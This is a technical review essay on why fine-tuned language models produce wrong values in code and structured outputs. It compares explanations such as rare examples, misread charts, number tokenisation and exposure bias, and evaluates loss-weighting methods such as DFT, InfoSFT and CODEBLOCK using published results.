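Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, sorted by hand 557 wrong solutions that six models had written for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tended to make more errors in constant values, while small models more often wrote meaningless code or left out several steps. In one task, GPT-4 had to count sentences starting with the word "I" but checked only for the letter, so its code would also count "It rained". Adding a space to the search string fixes the error.

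This fits the idea that value errors remain once a model has learned everything else, but GPT-4's error profile rests on only 18 wrong solutions. The study also offers good evidence against blaming the errors on a few tokens. Over 40% of the error locations were wrong or missing blocks of code, and Wang and colleagues report that 84% of the incorrect code was more than 50 edits away from a correct version.

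A large error can still start with one token. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a function should remove the oldest item from a cache, but the model writes `self` where it needs `next`, and the rest of the function follows the wrong approach. Counting the edits needed to fix the function cannot distinguish this single-token error from a plan that was wrong from the beginning. HumanEval also contains small algorithmic problems with few values to copy, so its mix of errors may differ a lot from that of CAD programs or data records.

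Hardware code depends more on small details. *InCoder-32B*, which presents a model for industrial programming, examines 1,882 of the model's failures across nine benchmarks. On RealBench, which requires modules in the chip-design language Verilog, 71% of failures involved malformed literals, incorrect port declarations or mismatched bit widths. A Verilog literal such as `8'd200` specifies a width of 8 bits, a decimal base and a value of 200, and ports are a module's named inputs and outputs. These errors occur in short pieces of text, but the paper classes them as compilation and syntax errors, and a compiler can catch many of them, unlike a wrong hole diameter in a CAD program.

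Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. In code for microcontrollers, 47% of failures came from references to library functions that were undefined or had the wrong types. In CAD programs, 93% of failures were geometric, mostly because the model got a convention for rotation angles wrong and turned shapes around the wrong axis. On another Verilog benchmark, 46% of failures were outputs that didn't follow the required format, which is a failure of boilerplate. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the model gets a value wrong.

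### Why average loss still tracks ability

Recent evidence suggests that average loss is a good guide to how capable models are. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should adopt perplexity, or equivalently cross-entropy loss, as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, meaning models before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that the models had not trained on.

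*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) stresses that loss measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived performance. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

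Models have also improved greatly with little change in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured.

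Average loss can measure general ability well and still measure value accuracy poorly, because the two involve different comparisons. OpenAI tested successive models on the same text. The unavoidable loss from coding style is about the same for each model, so it largely cancels out, and easy tokens have little loss left to remove. Most of the improvement must come from harder tokens, which makes a lower average a sign of a better model.

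Developers who fine-tune one model on one format are looking for much smaller changes. In the 200-token script, raising the probability of each value token from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubled the share of scripts with correct values, but it lowered the mean loss by only 0.004, about a fortieth of the recent yearly fall in OpenAI's record. Even if average loss ranks ten models perfectly, an engineer can't tell from it whether the best one gets hole diameters right 60% or 99% of the time.

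### What to report instead

Developers can calculate loss by token role from the per-token losses they already have. A parser can label the reference tokens as literals, names, keywords or punctuation, and the developer averages the loss within each group. In the opening example, the average loss is 0.001 for boilerplate and 0.051 for values, compared with 0.006 across all tokens.

Where the roles are unclear, a developer may be able to adapt LongPPL by scoring each token with and without the prompt. Tokens that become much more probable with the prompt depend on what the user asked for. A strong separate model should do this scoring. If the fine-tuned model did it, the minimum-probability rule would remove the values it predicts worst, which are the ones the developer most needs to see.

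Models split numbers into tokens differently, so it is best to sum the loss over all of a value's tokens before averaging. Small samples are another problem. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* found that examples with fewer than ten key tokens often gave unstable results, with occasional extreme spikes. A tool call may have only three or four value tokens, so developers should pool these tokens across the whole test set, as *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* does with key tokens.

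When loss is computed on a reference output, the model predicts each token from correct preceding tokens. Developers therefore also need to let the model write complete outputs and check each field, such as the diameter of a hole or the city in an address. For CAD, measuring the finished solid is safer than comparing numbers in the code, because different programs can build the same part. Tool calls need separate scores for the function name and the arguments, because a model can choose the right function but give it the wrong arguments.

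A high average accuracy across fields can also hide how many records contain an error. If a record has 20 fields and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 36% of records are entirely correct, so it helps to report both the accuracy of each field and the share of records with every field right.

It is useful to measure value accuracy among outputs that run because an output can run and still be wrong. On RealBench's module tasks, first attempts compiled at similar rates for *InCoder-32B* (74.8%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69.2%). But only 62.7% and 33.5% of all first attempts passed functional tests, which is roughly 84% and 48% of those that compiled.

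This measure can also fall when a model improves. Suppose 60 of 100 programs run, and 48 of those 60 (80%) have correct values. After more training, another 30 programs run, but they are for harder tasks and only 15 have correct values. Accuracy among running programs drops to 70%, even though the number of correct programs rises from 48 to 63. Reporting the counts next to the percentages prevents this from looking like a decline.

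## What else could make the values wrong?

A model can write wrong hole diameters even when training gave it plenty of signal about them. If too little signal is the cause, the model should still predict the diameters poorly in its training examples, and giving the diameters more weight should help. Five other causes can produce the same error, but the evidence for them differs.

### Too few examples

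Suppose 20 of the 100,000 plotting scripts in a training set use `hatch`, an option that fills bars with stripes. A model may memorise those 20 scripts and still not recognise when a new chart needs the option. Multiplying the loss on `hatch` by 5 makes the model learn the same scripts sooner, but it adds no new charts to learn from.

Early work on database queries gives a clear example of a model omitting a rare value. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained models to turn questions about a table into queries in SQL, the standard database language. One question concerned a successor seated on March 4, 1850, and the baseline model left out the year. It tended to write words that were common in its training data, such as "march" and "4". A second model could choose only from the question, the table's column names and SQL's keywords, so it could copy a rare word without having learned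 to produce it. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 35.9% to 53.3%. The restriction also helps with column names, so rare values probably explain only part of the gain. Current models copy from their prompts far better than those of 2017, so option names that are absent from the prompt, like `hatch`, are the greater concern.

Xu, Liu and Song (2017), in *SQLNet*, measured how much familiarity with the tables helps. The standard test for this task uses tables that don't appear in training. When they reshuffled the data so that every table appeared in training at least once, the share of correct results rose from 60.4% to 63.9% for their version of Seq2SQL and from 68.0% to 70.3% for their own model. The reshuffling also changed the test questions, so these gains are approximate.

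If the problem is a shortage of examples, the loss on a rare value should be low in the training scripts and high in held-out ones, and new examples of `hatch` should help much more than repeating the old ones. If the problem is too little signal, the loss should be high in both sets of scripts.

### Misread inputs

A vision model may misread a bar of height 47 as 42 and then write 42 in the code, so the error comes from reading the chart rather than writing the code. Extra weight on data values might eventually teach the model to read charts better, but it might also make it memorise the training charts.

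Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *CharTide*, treat reading and writing as separate skills. They share the complaint about boilerplate, which they say takes up "a disproportionate share of the token space" and leads models to memorise templates. But they leave the token weights alone and change the training data. Besides pairs of charts and code, they train on charts with captions, which exercises reading, and on captions with code, which exercises writing. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on ChartMimic, a benchmark of 600 charts:

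| Training data | Programs that run | Low-level score | High-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 chart–code pairs | 84.5% | 68.9 | 75.7 |
| 800,000 pairs | 91.3% | 77.5 | 85.3 |
| 1 million pairs | 92.0% | 77.6 | 85.1 |
| 1 million pairs + 500,000 chart captions | 92.5% | 78.8 | 86.4 |
| The same + 400,000 caption–code pairs | 94.3% | 79.3 | 87.4 |

The low-level score compares text, layout, chart type and colour, and the high-level score is GPT-4o's rating of how closely the two charts match. The last 200,000 pairs made almost no difference, consistent with the plateau others have found in SFT on charts. Adding captions then improved both scores but had little effect on whether programs ran, while adding caption–code pairs mainly made more programs run. These results fit the idea that errors in reading charts are separate from errors in writing code.

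The evidence is only suggestive. Each step adds data as well as variety, and the test includes no comparison with 1.5 million ordinary pairs. The final high-level score is 87.4 in this test but 86.4 in the paper's main results, and using the lower score would eliminate the last step's gain on that measure. Neither score checks data values directly, so bar heights may not have improved.

A filtering step in the same paper gives a better idea of how often models misread charts. GPT-5 wrote ten questions about each of roughly 30,000 charts, and the researchers kept only the 20,000 or so on which a vision model with 30 billion parameters answered at least nine correctly. The model got two or more questions wrong on about a third of the charts, although some of GPT-5's own answers may have been wrong.

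Models can also misread text. Xu and colleagues had their SQL-writing model focus on different words of the question for each column it considered, such as "number" for a column headed "No.". This raised the share of correct WHERE clauses, which give the conditions that rows must meet, from 67.1% to 70.0%.

To test for misreading, a developer can put the true data values in the prompt as text. If the model then writes them correctly, it was misreading the chart. If it still writes wrong values, better vision won't help. Misread heights should also tend to be close to the true ones, and enlarging the image should reduce the errors.

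### Numbers treated as names

Cross-entropy ignores numerical distance. If a model with a single token for each number gives the correct value, 80, a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 whether the remaining 0.9 is on 79 or on 8. Splitting numbers into several tokens doesn't fix this. *Estimating Numbers without Regression* (2023) gives the example of $799, which is split into the tokens 79 and 9 and has no tokens in common with $800.

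Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, add a penalty for distance, the number token loss (NTL):

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · NTL

They usually set λ to 0.3 and apply the penalty only where the reference has a number token. If v is the reference number and the model gives probability pⱼ to a token with value vⱼ, the two main versions of the penalty at one position are

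squared error: (v − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ)²

Wasserstein distance: Σⱼ pⱼ |v − vⱼ|

The squared error compares the reference with the model's average prediction, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the reference is 4 and the model puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the penalty is zero. The Wasserstein version avoids this problem by averaging each possible value's distance from the reference. In the example with 80, it adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.27 to the loss if the misplaced probability is on 79, and 0.3 × 0.9 × 72 = 19.4 if it is on 8. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) independently developed a similar squared-error loss.

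A single large number token can dominate a loss that penalizes numerical distance, so Zausinger and colleagues recommend splitting numbers into digits. The penalty then measures distance rather crudely. If the reference is 805, writing 705 counts as an error of 1 and writing 809 as an error of 4. If the reference is 80 and the model stops after the 8, the wrong token is a comma or a bracket, which has no numerical value, so the distance penalty is zero.

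The reported gains are still substantial. The Wasserstein version raised the accuracy of a 220-million-parameter T5 language model from 64% to 75% on familiar kinds of maths questions and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. A 3-billion-parameter T5 improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When T5 predicted how funny people found a joke, its typical error fell from 2.01 to 1.81, close to the error of a version with a dedicated numerical output. Scores on a reading-comprehension task did not change.

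Some of the improvement in arithmetic seems to come from splitting numbers into digits. On a smaller arithmetic task, splitting them raised accuracy on harder questions from 5% to 9% with ordinary cross-entropy, and the new loss added one more percentage point. On questions like those in training, the model with digit tokens did slightly better without the new loss.

Newer results also cast doubt on distance as the explanation. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *CharTide*, compared number-aware losses on seven sets of maths problems. Their own loss moves probability towards the correct digit regardless of how far away the other digits are. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 52.9% with cross-entropy, 53.8% with NTL and 55.1% with their loss. Adding NTL's distances to their loss lowered accuracy to 54.3%. They argue that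 digits often serve as symbols, as in dates, addresses and serial numbers, where closeness means little.

On GSM8K, training with NTL produced slightly more exactly correct answers than training with cross-entropy (55.1% against 54.0%), but the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was higher (0.78 against 0.72). A loss that works by teaching distance should lower the average error. There is also some evidence that NTL does work this way. On multiplication, Zausinger and colleagues tried a weaker penalty in which the farthest digit counted at most three times as much as the nearest. It did better than cross-entropy but worse than the full penalty.

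Both losses also increase the training signal on digits, so part of their benefit may come from extra emphasis alone, which would support the original complaint about equal weighting. Neither paper's main comparisons test this by including ordinary cross-entropy with a larger weight on number tokens. However, Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained with ordinary cross-entropy was already more certain about digits than about other tokens, with an average entropy of about 0.1 compared with 0.3 to 0.5. Many digits in a worked solution are copied from earlier ones, and a model can be confidently wrong, but this result doesn't suggest that the model had barely learned digits.

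A model trained with cross-entropy can also learn indirectly which numbers are close to each other. If similar charts have reference values of 79, 80 and 81, a model that matches how often each value appears will spread its probability over these neighbouring numbers. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) found that models can learn to predict numbers with ordinary cross-entropy, though it did not study numbers embedded in other text.

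If the values are wrong because the loss ignores how far a predicted number is from the correct one, a distance penalty should reduce numerical errors more than an equally strong plain weight does, and it should have no effect on wrong names and options. It should also matter little when the prompt states the value, because the same prediction then minimizes the loss with either method. If the user asks for a hole at 22 mm, for example, both losses are lowest when the model puts all its probability on 22.

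### Several correct programs, one reference

A query for men over 18 can check age or gender first and return the same result. If the reference query checks age first, cross-entropy penalises a model for starting with gender. Zhong and colleagues gave this as their reason for using reinforcement learning. They first trained Seq2SQL on reference queries, then had it write its own WHERE clauses and ran the queries. The reward was +1 for the right result, −1 for a wrong result and −2 for an invalid query.

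Reinforcement learning raised the share of right results from 57.1% to 59.4%, and the share of queries that matched the reference word for word from 47.4% to 48.3%. The first measure accepts conditions in any order, so reordering can't explain the 2.3-point gain. The model without reinforcement learning also made mistakes more serious than word order. In a question about a race in which A. J. Foyt had pole position, it added a condition that the track was also "a.j. foyt". The model with reinforcement learning left that condition out.

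Xu and colleagues made the order of conditions irrelevant by changing the output's structure. Their model, SQLNet, fills in a template that already contains SELECT, WHERE and AND. It predicts how many conditions the query needs, picks that many columns, and then chooses an operator and a value for each. No condition depends on another, so there is no order to learn. SQLNet returned the right result for 68.0% of test questions without any reinforcement learning. Seq2SQL scored 59.4% in its original paper and 60.4% in Xu and colleagues' own version.

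The paper somewhat overstates its headline improvement of 9 to 13 points. The 13 comes from comparing SQLNet's 61.3% on a measure that ignores order with Seq2SQL's 48.3% on one that requires an exact match. When both scores ignore order, the gap is 9.7 points. When the measure is query results, SQLNet leads the team's own version of Seq2SQL by 7.6 points.

SQLNet's breakdown also suggests that order was a small part of the problem. Accepting any order raised Seq2SQL's accuracy on WHERE clauses only from 60.2% to 61.2%. Predicting conditions as a set brought it to 67.1%, but this changed several other things too. The template supplies the keywords, so none of the training signal goes to producing them. The loss also gives three times as much weight to columns that belong in the clause as to those that don't. SQLNet is a good example of a remedy without rewards, but its results don't rule out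 unequal learning as part of the original problem.

In other tasks, different correct programs contain different steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *APOLLO*, give the example of a company with long-term debt of $3,794 million and total debt of $4.7 billion. The reference program finds the ratio by multiplying 4.7 by 1,000 and dividing 3,794 by the result. Dividing 3,794 by 4.7 and then by 1,000 gives the same 0.81, but cross-entropy penalises it. They added equivalent programs to the training data, such as ones with the two numbers in an addition swapped, and then used the same rewards as Seq2SQL. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, 68.0% of their model's answers were right and 65.6% of its programs matched the reference, so alternative programs accounted for at most a few points.

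Plotting code probably allows more variety. *CharTide* uses a reward based on the finished chart, so any code that draws the right chart can score well. A vision model answers questions about the chart, and the reward combines the share of correct answers with a measure of visual similarity. Training with this reward raised the high-level score from 86.4 to 91.6 and the share of programs that ran from 94.3% to 96.7%. It's unclear how much of the gain came from no longer relying on a single reference, because the reward also gives direct feedback on values.

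Ambiguity can cause wrong values when a model mixes two correct versions. A 200 by 150 plate needs the numbers 200 and 150 if the program draws a rectangle, but corners at ±100 and ±75 if it draws lines around the centre. A model that begins with one method and takes a number from the other builds the wrong plate. Ambiguity doesn't always cause errors, though. If half the references check age first and half check gender first, the model's best prediction for the first column is 50% each, and the first condition it writes determines the second.

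A developer can test whether ambiguity is the cause by rewriting every reference in one standard form, for example with conditions in alphabetical order or every plate as a rectangle. If it is, ordinary SFT on the rewritten data should improve the values without new weights or rewards. If training has neglected the values, standardising the programs should help much less, although it also reduces training noise by making the boilerplate more predictable.

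### Unfamiliar prefixes

SFT trains a model to predict each token from the reference text before it, but in use the model has to continue from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, a model writing a CAD program might give a plate a width of 60 instead of 80 and then have to place a hole at the centre. Its training programs never contained a wrong width, so SFT hasn't trained it to choose between 30, the centre of the plate it wrote, and 40, the centre of the correct plate.

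*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) proves that in the worst case the resulting divergence grows with the square of the output's length. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that SFT with uniform weights cannot close the gap. But changing the weights would not close it either if the model still trained only on reference prefixes.

Exposure bias also can't explain every wrong value, because the mismatch has no effect until the model first departs from the reference. A harmless departure, such as `plt.plot` in place of `ax.plot`, can still leave the model with an unfamiliar prefix. But if the first departure is a wrong diameter, exposure bias didn't cause it.

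*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) has the cleanest recent test. It studies models that carry out tasks by typing commands, and it trained Qwen3.5-9B on four datasets with the same tasks. A different model wrote the prefixes in each dataset, while a stronger model, GLM-5.2, wrote all the continuations. Only the continuations counted towards the loss. The trained model solved 33.3% of test tasks on the first attempt when Qwen3.5-9B had written the prefixes, and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 had written them. Prefixes from two other Qwen models gave results in between.

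This suggests that the source of the prefix has a modest effect. The results are averages of three runs, with reported spreads of 1.4 points for the model's own prefixes and 2.4 for GLM-5.2's. An agent's record of commands is also very different from a short tool call.

Output length probably also affects whether the values are right. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models compressed to fewer than three bits per parameter and then retrained on fixed prefixes. The models kept 56% to 59% of their original performance on tasks with answers of about 130 tokens, but only 27% at about 410 tokens and 16% at about 3,200, though the tasks with longer answers were also harder. Further training on the models' own outputs helped a lot, but it included rewards for correct answers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prefixes alone.

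*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports a larger effect. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on competition maths fell from 61% to 29% when it had to continue from the first half of a solution sampled from its own base model. It was not also tested on the first halves of its own solutions, so the drop may partly reflect how hard the weaker solutions were to complete correctly.

An error can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models kept going for longer on a repetitive task when they could see fewer of their earlier turns, and so fewer of their past mistakes. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the 2025 paper found this effect in models of every size tested, but the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

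Reference prefixes worked better in other experiments. *S²LMR* (2026), a system that retrieves passages in several steps, did about equally well with correct and self-generated prefixes at the length it trained on, and better with correct ones on longer texts. In *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026), a small model scored higher on financial tasks when a teacher model corrected the small model's own prefixes than when the teacher wrote the prefixes (59.5 against 57.6). Plain training on reference answers led to a higher score than either method, but weakened the model's general abilities the most.

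Developers can look for exposure bias by comparing the model's error rate after reference prefixes with its error rate after prefixes it wrote itself. If each of a script's 20 values is wrong 5% of the time after a reference prefix, a script should contain one wrong value on average. If the model's own scripts average three, earlier departures from the reference are probably making later values worse. If they average about one, something else is causing the errors.

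Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it could make values more accurate by reducing exposure bias, even if equal weighting had done no harm. To tell these two explanations apart, a developer could have a stronger model correct and continue the model's partial outputs, then train the model on those continuations with ordinary SFT, which weights every token equally and uses no reward.

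## Does weighting value tokens more heavily help?

Developers have given tool calls extra weight in training since at least 2023, but few experiments show whether this makes the values in those calls more accurate. Most studies that test token weights choose tokens by the probability the model assigns them, regardless of their role in the output. Their results conflict on whether unlikely tokens should get more weight or less.

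### Weights set by role

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ModelScope-Agent*, trained open models to call tools on a dataset of 598,000 dialogues. They gave a weight of 2 to the important parts of each call, such as tool names, parameters and web addresses. The rest of the assistant's text got a weight of 1, and the user's prompt got 0. Their best model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, picked the right tool 87% of the time and scored 68% on arguments, with half credit for a correct argument with the wrong value. They compared different base models, not different weights, so these scores don't measure the effect of the doubled weight.

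A weight of 2 is also a fairly mild change. In the 200-token script from earlier, it raises the values' share of the pull on the model from 85% to 92% once the model has learned the boilerplate, or from 22% to 36% if the boilerplate varies in style.

AgentTune, a software library that Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, uses similar weights: 2 for tool calls, 1 for the model's reasoning and final text, and 0 for the results that tools return. Their reason is that a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. The weight applies to the whole call, so braces and field names also count double, and the values gain no weight relative to them. The library's strongest result, a rise from 60% to 69% in exact answers to questions about legal contracts, came from GRPO, so it isn't evidence for the weights.

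Phan, Chinthavali and colleagues (2026) compared several losses in *POTracker*. Their task was to convert reports of US power outages into a standard XML format, which marks each field with named tags. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 900 reports (including those used for validation) and tested it on 100. One loss gave extra weight to every vocabulary item that contains an angle bracket, and another to every token inside a tag. Both therefore emphasised boilerplate, the reverse of what critics of equal weighting recommend.

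On a score that averages the similarity of text and tags, the two weighted versions reached 15.9% and 16.1%, and the untrained model reached 16.2%. Handwritten conversion rules reached 61.5%, and a model trained with the loss that Phan and colleagues propose reached 69.1%. The comparison has no run with ordinary cross-entropy, so we can't conclude from it that weighting failed. Both weighted versions scored only 3.5% on tags. Hundreds of examples in a rigid format normally teach a model at least the format, so this low score suggests a problem with those runs rather than with the weights.

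The winning loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy based on how much the model's decoded text differs from the reference. Decoding picks the most probable token at each position, and a tiny change in the model's parameters usually leaves those picks unchanged. As the algorithm is written, the penalty therefore changes the reported loss but passes no gradient to the model. If the code works the same way, the study's best result came from ordinary cross-entropy, which weights every token equally.

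*Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of emphasis, using short answers that follow long reasoning. The training data had separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. One version of each model was trained on everything, and another was trained only on the answer, with the reasoning still visible as context. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

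| Model | Accuracy, trained on everything | Accuracy, trained on answers only | Correct format, trained on everything | Correct format, trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 70.9% | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.0% | 71.8% | 96.0% | 0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.7% | 62.8% | 95.6% | 6.8% |

Accuracy also rose on two smaller Qwen models. However, another language model judged the answers, so an answer could count as correct without its tags. A program that looked for the tags would have found nothing usable in Qwen2.5-7B's output, which would be a complete failure for a tool call or a data record.

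The accuracy gains may come from no longer training the model to imitate the reference reasoning, rather than from emphasis on the answer. A model trained only on answers can reason in its own way, which may work better.

Shi and colleagues recommend training on everything first and then on the answers alone. This kept the format correct in at least 90% of outputs for the three models in the table and raised accuracy to 77.9%, 73.7% and 61.1%. Their main reported result, a gain of about 5% over ordinary SFT, comes from this method. They didn't test a second stage of ordinary SFT, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

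### Training on selected pieces of code

Deng and colleagues go further than reweighting and give most tokens no weight at all. Their method, CODEBLOCK, works in four steps:

1. A larger model rates 300,000 coding examples for quality. The method combines these ratings with a bonus for unusual features and keeps the best 30,000.
2. A parser divides each program into small complete units, such as an assignment, a condition or a function call.
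3. The untrained model scores each unit by how poorly it predicts the names, literals and operators inside. Units that feed many later steps get a bonus if their score is already high.
4. Training applies the loss to the top units, up to about a third of the code tokens, and to 60% of the tokens in any surrounding explanation. The rest stays in the context but adds nothing to the loss.

The score in the third step is the average of (1 − p^q)/q over the tokens, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. Each token's term behaves like −log p when q is near 0, but it can never exceed 1/q, so a single token with a very low p can't dominate the average.

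CODEBLOCK averaged 54.2, 65.5 and 57.5 on six coding benchmarks with three different models, compared with 52.7, 65.1 and 54.5 for training on every token of all 300,000 examples. It applied the loss to only 6.9% as many tokens. This is weaker evidence against equal weighting than it may seem, because much of the reduction comes from dropping nine in ten examples, and a random selection with the same token budget scored 52.9, 64.4 and 55.7.

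A fairer comparison keeps the 30,000 chosen examples and changes only which tokens the model trains on. The smallest model scored 52.5 when trained on all the tokens in those examples and 54.2 when trained on only the selected units. The gap was widest on HumanEval, at 4.2 points, or about seven of its 164 tasks. On the full version of BigCodeBench, which tests varied library calls, the model trained on all tokens was slightly ahead, by 30.1 to 29.9. Selecting tokens therefore seems to help a little, but not on the benchmark most like plotting scripts and tool calls.

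In another experiment, which is more relevant to values, they trained one model on the individual tokens it predicted worst and another on the complete units around such tokens, with the same total number of code tokens. The model trained on complete units scored 11.7 points higher on average. When they chose the worst-predicted tenth of tokens, those tokens only partly covered 92% of the units they touched.

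They explain this with a short proof. Suppose the model always picks its most probable token and makes its first mistake in a unit at some position. The reference token there has a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the summed loss over the whole unit is below 0.69, the model must therefore reproduce the unit exactly. Training on isolated tokens leaves some of the unit's tokens out of that sum. In `total = price * qty`, for example, the loss wouldn't constrain the `*` if it wasn't among the chosen tokens.

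This is a good reason not to train only on hole diameters. It doesn't rule out giving the diameters a weight of 2 or 5 and keeping the other tokens at 1, which Deng and colleagues didn't test. Their priorities also differ from those of someone who needs correct values, because they give low priority to rare literals that no later computation uses, such as the transparency of a line in a plotting script.

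### The reward hidden in SFT

A different group of methods sets each weight from the model's own probability for the reference token. The argument for them starts by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. In a simple policy gradient, the model samples a token a with probability pₐ, and the algorithm multiplies the gradient of log pₐ by a reward. If r is the reference token, the SFT gradient can be written in the same form:

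∇ log pᵣ = Σₐ pₐ · (1[a = r] / pₐ) · ∇ log pₐ

The term 1[a = r] is 1 for the reference token and 0 for any other. SFT therefore has the same average effect as sampling tokens from the model and giving a reward of 1/p for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward for matching a token with probability 0.95 is 1.05, but for a token with probability 0.05 it is 20.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this for whole outputs in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They argue that the factor 1/p makes training unstable and encourages overfitting. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by p, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. This cancels 1/p, so every match gets a reward of 1.

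The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove that SFT has a fault, so the case for DFT has to rest on experiments. A token with probability 0.05 gets a reward of 20 only in the 5% of samples where it appears, so its average contribution is 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as for any other token. SFT never draws those samples, so it avoids the noise that such an uneven reward would normally cause. Its gradient on the reference token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which can't exceed 1.

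### Opposite weights

Several groups have proposed other weighting rules. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) give the most weight to tokens that the model considers moderately likely. They look for the update that brings the model closest to the full range of expert answers for a given amount of change. The best rule would compare the model's probability for each token with the expert's. Since the expert's is unknown, they replace it with a constant, 0.93, based on how confident models typically are in their own output.

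*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two methods that use entropy. EAFT gives more weight to positions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and IDFT combines entropy with the probability of the reference token. Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, reduces the weight of examples the model already predicts well.

The table gives each method's weight for a reference token at three probabilities. H is the entropy, and logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)).

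| Method | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Focal loss | (1 − p)² | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| DFT | p | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| InfoSFT | p · max(0, logit(0.93) − logit(p)) | 0.28 | 1.29 | 0 |
| EAFT | H / log K | 0.07 to 1.00 | 0.23 to 0.72 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| IDFT | p^(exp(−H) / p) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.85 | 0.96 |

The exponent in focal loss is adjustable, and 2 is a common choice. The last two rows show ranges because p alone doesn't determine the entropy. The ranges are calculated for 20 candidate tokens (K = 20), with the remaining probability either all on one other token or spread evenly over the other 19.

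A token's effect on the model depends on the pull, 1 − p, as well as on its weight. Plain SFT pulls 19 times as hard on a token with probability 0.05 as on one with probability 0.95. DFT pulls equally on both, at 0.0475, and about five times as hard on a token with probability 0.5. So in practice DFT also concentrates on tokens with mid-range probabilities, although its weight keeps rising with p.

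These differences matter most early in training. In the 200-token script, while the model is new to the format, the values provide 20% of the pull with plain SFT, 8% with InfoSFT and 4% with DFT. Once the model has learned the boilerplate, they provide 85%, 100% and 74%, respectively. If equal weighting gives values too little pull in a new format, DFT gives them even less.

Focal loss and DFT change the balance in opposite directions, yet both have produced good results. Focal loss improved the detection of objects in photographs, where most candidate regions are easy background. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that DFT reverses the logic of focal loss. They argue that models used to fit their training data too poorly, whereas large language models tend to memorise it.

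Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on 100,000 worked solutions raised its average score on five tests from 21.3 to 23.6 with SFT and to 37.2 with DFT. Another Qwen model scored 62.2 on the HumanEval coding test before training, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT. After DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "let", so DFT may help by not forcing the model to copy arbitrary wording.

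Some of the gain depends on how the tests were run. DFT multiplies the gradient of log p by p, where p is the probability of the reference token. This gives the gradient of p, so DFT maximises the average probability of the reference token. When several continuations are possible, that average is highest if the model puts all its probability on the most common one. If four scripts in five use `ax.plot`, DFT pushes its probability towards 1 instead of 0.8. This helps when the software samples tokens at the model's own probabilities, as in Wu and colleagues' maths tests.

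Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated the comparison, choosing the most probable token at each step. On the 500 maths problems in MATH500, the smaller Qwen maths model scored 61.6 after SFT, 59.2 after DFT and 66.2 after InfoSFT. The larger one still scored higher after DFT (65.4) than after SFT (53.4), and it reached 69.7 after InfoSFT. DFT will therefore probably help less than its published averages suggest when developers generate tool calls or CAD programs without random sampling.

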